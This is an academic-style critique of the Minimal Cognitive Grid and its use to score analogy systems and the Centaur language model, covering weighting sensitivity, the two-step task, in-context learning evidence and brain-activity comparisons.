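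Anyone can check SME's points by reading its algorithm and finding the rule against double partners, but Donvito and Lieto base the LLMs' zeros partly on behaviour. GPT-4 often chooses a structurally wrong answer when the options include misleading ones, and the models' answers vary when researchers reword a problem. This is reasonable evidence against a strict built-in rule, but it cannot exclude a similar mechanism that sometimes fails, and people also make mistakes with analogies. Poor behaviour can thus lower an LLM's score twice, once under structure and once under performance match, though Donvito and Lieto say they treat the two as independent.

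### Are the performance marks fair?

Donvito and Lieto report that Llama's accuracy on Raven's test fell as the grids became more complex, as it does for people and for CogSketch, and they call this a similarity in error patterns. But in the table they mark Llama's errors as unlike those of people. Changing that mark would raise Llama's performance match on this test from 0.44 to about 0.94, slightly above the 0.923 of SME and CogSketch. The LLMs' total would rise only from 0.324 to 0.338, because this is one of nine results and performance match counts for a quarter of the total.

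Missing data have a larger effect, because a system's mark depends on accuracy alone when nobody has compared its errors with human errors. A GPT model that came within 7 percentage points of people at matching one-sentence stories gets 0.468, because Donvito and Lieto judged its errors to be unlike human ones. Flan-T5 gets a higher mark, 0.711, even though it fell about 40 points short of people on its test, because there were no data on its errors.

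METCL benefits in the same way. If a study found its errors unlike people's, its performance match would halve and its total would fall to 0.324, level with the LLMs. Its accuracy mark is also a guess. Seventy judges gave its metaphors an average of 5.99 out of 10, which was compared with a perfect 10 because no ratings of metaphors made by people were available.

The formula also lowers the score of a system that does better than people. CogSketch loses as much for being 18 points above the human median as it would for being 18 points below. An LLM that solved every Raven's problem would get a lower accuracy score than Llama, about 0.79 against 0.87. This is defensible in a measure of resemblance, but the result depends on which people the system is supposed to resemble. Lovett and colleagues presented their program as better than most adults, and Donvito and Lieto note that its score matches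 that of people around the 95th percentile. Compared with those people, the program would lose almost nothing. *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) reports that a later model matches adult performance, which would suit this formula better.

Donvito and Lieto also left out some relevant evidence. On each of 20 geometric analogy problems, the program combining SME and CogSketch chose the answer that most people preferred. The program also needed more processing for problems that took people longer, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.75 in its two modes. This is close to the evidence about procedure that Pylyshyn wanted, yet Donvito and Lieto list a complete lack of data on execution times as a limitation of their study.

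Lieto claims that the Grid allows a "nonsubjective evaluation". Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a rater still has to choose the theories, the tests and the human group, and decide what to do when evidence is missing.

### Do the weights decide the result?

Donvito and Lieto tested their constraint weights by raising or lowering each by 30%, one at a time, and rescaling the others. The ranking by structural ratio stayed the same every time. No choice of weights could put the LLMs ahead of SME, because SME meets four constraints, including the only one credited to the LLMs.

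SME's lead over METCL is less secure because it depends on how much weight each theory gets. Raising the weights of categorization and property selection by 30% together, and shrinking the other four to compensate, gives METCL 0.52 and SME 0.48. SME would still have a slightly higher total because of its performance match.

If the three dimensions are given equal weight, METCL stays ahead of the LLMs, 0.415 to 0.396, under the original measure of generality. Under the alternative measure, in which sensory and motor abilities count for only a fifth, the LLMs overtake it, 0.496 to 0.440. The LLMs do not overtake METCL when the alternative measure is used with the usual weights. SME and CogSketch score highest in every version.

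Donvito and Lieto call the reversal paradoxical, because a system built without cognitive constraints outranks one built on a psychological theory, and they keep their original weights. Surprise alone is a poor reason to keep them. They also present the low structural score of LLMs as an expected result that helps validate the method, but expected results give a method little support if its users reject the weights that produce unexpected ones. Their better reason for keeping the weights is the Grid's purpose. If the Grid is meant to predict whether a system can explain human thinking, breadth and good performance should not make up for missing mechanisms.

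A weighted sum does not enforce that principle. A system with none of the six mechanisms but full marks for generality and performance match would score about 0.505, well above METCL, even though the paper's argument implies that such a system would explain nothing about how people do the task.

Performance match has a similar problem. *Differentiating robotic behavior and artificial intelligence from animal behavior and biological intelligence* (2001), a commentary on Webb's article, argues that a simulation's failure justifies rejecting a model, but its success does not justify accepting it. In the Grid, failing to match human behaviour only lowers a system's score, and the system can make up the lost points elsewhere. Requiring a minimum structural score for a system to count as an explanatory model would fit Lieto's argument better. Donvito and Lieto suggest that future work could define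 thresholds for each dimension, after researchers have applied the Grid to systems whose mechanisms they already understand.

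## What the distinction implies for language models

Lieto and his co-authors have applied the distinction most fully to Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Its makers present it as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell wanted. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that it imitates human choices without sharing the mechanisms behind them. Their method, LAPITHS, combines the Minimal Cognitive Grid with two experiments.

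### The case for Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had written out as text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total, only to predict the participants' responses.

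They measure error by the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, then average over all choices. Guessing between two options gives an error of 0.693, and perfect prediction gives 0.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
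| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues also had it make its own choices and fed them back to it as input, which is a harder test than predicting a real person's next move. On one task, its runs showed the same mix of learning strategies as human players' runs.

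Centaur's developers call it a "foundation model of human cognition", but say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory. Da Pelo and colleagues go further and treat it as already a candidate for such a theory.

### The two-step task and its four constraints

Da Pelo and colleagues focus on the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues used to test both Centaur's choices and its resemblance to the brain. A player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. There the player picks one of two aliens, who gives the player treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the game.

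Suppose you pick the rocket that usually goes to the blue planet, but it takes you to the red one, where you get treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever action came before a reward, so it picks the same rocket again. A model-based learner takes the routes into account and switches to the other rocket, which goes to the red planet more often. People seem to mix the two strategies.

Model-free learning adjusts a value estimate after each outcome:

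new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

Model-based learning calculates a rocket's value from where the rocket is likely to go. If the best alien on the blue planet is worth 0.3 and the best on the red planet 0.6, the blue rocket is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. The red rocket is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Da Pelo and colleagues turned these two mechanisms into constraints and added two about memory:

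| Constraint | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental learning from feedback | 1/3 | 0 |
| Planning with the transition probabilities | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeping information between choice and outcome | 1/6 | 1 |
| Limited memory capacity | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur's structural score S is therefore 0.17. It scores 0.375 for generality and 0.96 for performance match, and its total is 0.42. Raising or lowering the weights by 30% gives totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

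*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that Centaur is general at all, because it performs the same task, continuing a text, in all 160 experiments. But at that level of description, a person who reads instructions and presses keys in 160 experiments is also performing a single task.

The performance match rests on an odd comparison. Da Pelo and colleagues had no direct human baseline for predicting choices, so they used the error of a specialised cognitive model, 0.58, instead. Centaur's error is 0.51, so it loses points for predicting people's choices better than that model does.

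Da Pelo and colleagues make a stronger case about response times. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices where Centaur's predictions were more uncertain, and that Centaur's uncertainty tracked response times better than that of Llama or the cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur no credit for this because its uncertainty comes from the same choice probabilities it learned to match. The finding therefore adds no separate evidence about procedure, and the time the network itself takes does not depend on how hard a person finds the choice.

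### Can a network learn without changing its weights?

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur does not meet the first constraint, partly because its weights stay frozen during the task. But they first define the constraint as an immediate, local update of "the estimates guiding subsequent choices", and then restate it as a requirement on the model's parameters.

The two are different, as their own baseline model shows. Researchers fit its five settings, including the learning rate, to one group of people, then keep them fixed while the model predicts other people's choices. Only its value estimates change from trial to trial. A language model has no explicit table of estimates, but it might compute them in its activations, the temporary numbers it produces as it processes the record of earlier trials.

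In principle, a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, can learn from prediction errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that, with suitable fixed weights, each layer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning, which uses prediction errors to correct value estimates. However, the constraint requires learning one trial at a time, and each round covers all the recorded steps at once, so the network updates its estimates layer by layer instead.

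In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for similar estimates in Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the model underlying Centaur. Several of them also worked on Centaur. They used a simpler two-step task, in which a given choice always led to the same place and the rewards were fixed. A learner that takes future rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards.

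They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the learner's prediction error. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and behaved less like the learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to prediction error did not make Llama behave less like the learner.

Switching a feature off is important because a network may contain information it never uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers could read an ideal predictor's estimates from the activations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, but could not steer the model's predictions by intervening on them.

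Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with their learner is imperfect and that they have not traced the circuit that produces the signal. They also did not study Centaur or the standard task with its unreliable rockets. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) later found a related signal in a Qwen model, reported in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They switched off the 1% of units in one layer that best predicted whether the model would solve a problem, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Switching off random units made little difference. But the selected units track the model's chances of success as it reasons, which is different from learning from rewards over many trials, and Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary.

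The first constraint should therefore be marked "unknown" for Centaur, but the Grid has no such mark. If Centaur received the point for this constraint, S would rise to 0.5 and the total to 0.59. The functional/structural ratio would fall from 4.72 to 0.98, just below 1, which Da Pelo and colleagues treat as the boundary between functional and structural models.

The zero for planning is easier to defend, though not because the behaviour merely "emerges". Planning requires using the structure of a task, and a network can encode that structure but use it poorly. When Demircan and colleagues had Llama predict a walk through a network of linked words, its features matched a running forecast of future visits better than they matched the transition probabilities, with correlations of up to 0.62 and 0.49 respectively. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested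 whether models can use a layout learned from such a walk. On a four-by-four grid, the models applied rules about the layout correctly only about 40% of the time, and a crude guessing strategy would get about 30% on the one-step rules. When the prompt described the layout outright, some models exceeded 75%.

### Matching Centaur's choices

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur without training anything on human choices. They gave five general LLMs a file about the two-step task from which they could retrieve information. The errors ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek R1, against 0.51 for Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues concluded that a close fit to human behaviour is fairly easy to achieve and provides little evidence about mechanisms.

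For every trial, the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure, while human players learn this only after choosing, and only for the alien they chose. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current trial's rewards, the error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Centaur had no such list and used the record of earlier trials. The experiment illustrates how a system can fit human choices using information that no human player had, but it does not show that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce without that information.

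The error figures are uncertain. The hosted models did not reliably report probabilities, so Da Pelo and colleagues asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers, using a setting meant to make a model always give its most likely answer. The counts therefore mostly reflect stray variation between calls, and the researchers advise against a strict comparison with Centaur.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides a fairer demonstration by comparing Centaur with much smaller models fine-tuned on human choices. On one version of the two-step task, the best smaller model's error was within about 0.01 of Centaur's. This supports the argument that good predictions do not single out one network's inner workings. Because the smaller models were fine-tuned on human choices, the result does not show that such fine-tuning is unnecessary.

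### Matching brain activity

Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They trained a linear model to predict activity in each brain region from Centaur's activations, then tested it on scans it had not seen. The correlation peaked at about 0.37. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model.

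Centaur's advantage over the cognitive model proves little, because Centaur gives a linear model thousands of activations to use as predictors, while the cognitive model gives it only a handful of variables. But Llama is the same size as Centaur, so the difference between those two needs another explanation. Training on human choices may have made Centaur represent more of what matters in such tasks, which people's brains presumably represent too. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this could happen even if Centaur and the brain share no mechanism.

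Da Pelo and colleagues' own experiment adds little to this argument. They asked general LLMs to write down predicted activity in 14 brain regions after each choice, and obtained average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with human scans. But the prompt included an example of a typical activity pattern. Some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so a model that copied the example every time could score well without predicting any change from one trial to the next. A high correlation across regions therefore proves little. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that their correlations are not comparable with Centaur's. Theirs compare regions with one another at a single moment, whereas Centaur's measure how well its activations predict the activity of a given region.

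### Explaining a mind, resembling one and having one

Da Pelo and colleagues move between three claims that each need their own evidence: that language models do not explain human cognition, that they do not work as people do, and that they are not cognitive at all.

The claim about explanation is the best supported. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), by Mark Orr and colleagues, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms. Binz and colleagues largely accept this, and their most interesting result came from using Centaur to improve a simpler model. They studied people choosing between two products, each with four expert ratings. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues programmed this rule and looked for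 choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. An easily understood model, a weighted mix of counting ratings and following the most reliable expert, then fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

The explanation here is the weighted mix, and Centaur helped to find it. Lieto allows the model in the monkey experiment an indirect explanatory role, and the same seems true of Centaur.

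Whether language models work as people do has to be settled one mechanism at a time. Memory is a clear difference, since people hold three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can draw on a transcript of some 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Its errors on unfamiliar tasks are further evidence of a difference. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which presents a successor model, likewise finds that Centaur does worse on types of task missing from its training. Its full mark for human-like errors on the two-step task should therefore not be generalised to the whole model. Whether language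 models work as people do in value learning remains an open question.

Neither of the other claims implies that language models are not cognitive. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's competence merely because its strategy differs from the human one. Using the Grid to decide what counts as cognitive would risk this mistake. Centaur, for example, loses a sixth of the structural marks for having too much memory. That penalty makes sense for a model of people, but an octopus with a larger working memory than ours would be no less cognitive.

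Da Pelo and colleagues have a partial answer. They say that language models are not cognitive "under a structurally grounded notion of cognition" and propose a minimal cognitive core that apes could have as well as humans. It requires a system to integrate perceptions, to change its internal states in response to feedback and context, and to choose actions in a closed loop with its surroundings. This avoids the charge of human bias much better than the four constraints do. It also means that whether a model counts as cognitive depends on how people deploy it. Centaur reads text and has no body, but a language model would seem to close the loop, without any change to its weights, if it controlled a robot through the robot's cameras and motors. Da Pelo and colleagues have yet to say whether that would be enough.

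### Do human constraints make better machines?

Commonsense reasoning, the standard example for Lieto's engineering claim that copying human methods may help machines, now supports that claim poorly. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about the human level, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. OpenAI achieved this mainly by training a very large network on text, without building in a psychological theory of common sense.

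A written test covers only part of common sense, and the grid experiment shows that models can still fail at something that looks simple. Their improvement when the prompt spelled out the layout doesn't clearly support Lieto. An explicit map is the kind of structure a cognitive theory would supply, but with it the models no longer had to infer the map themselves, which was half the task. To test the engineering claim, someone would have to add a human-inspired mechanism to a current model and compare it with the same model without that mechanism, giving both equal training and computing power.
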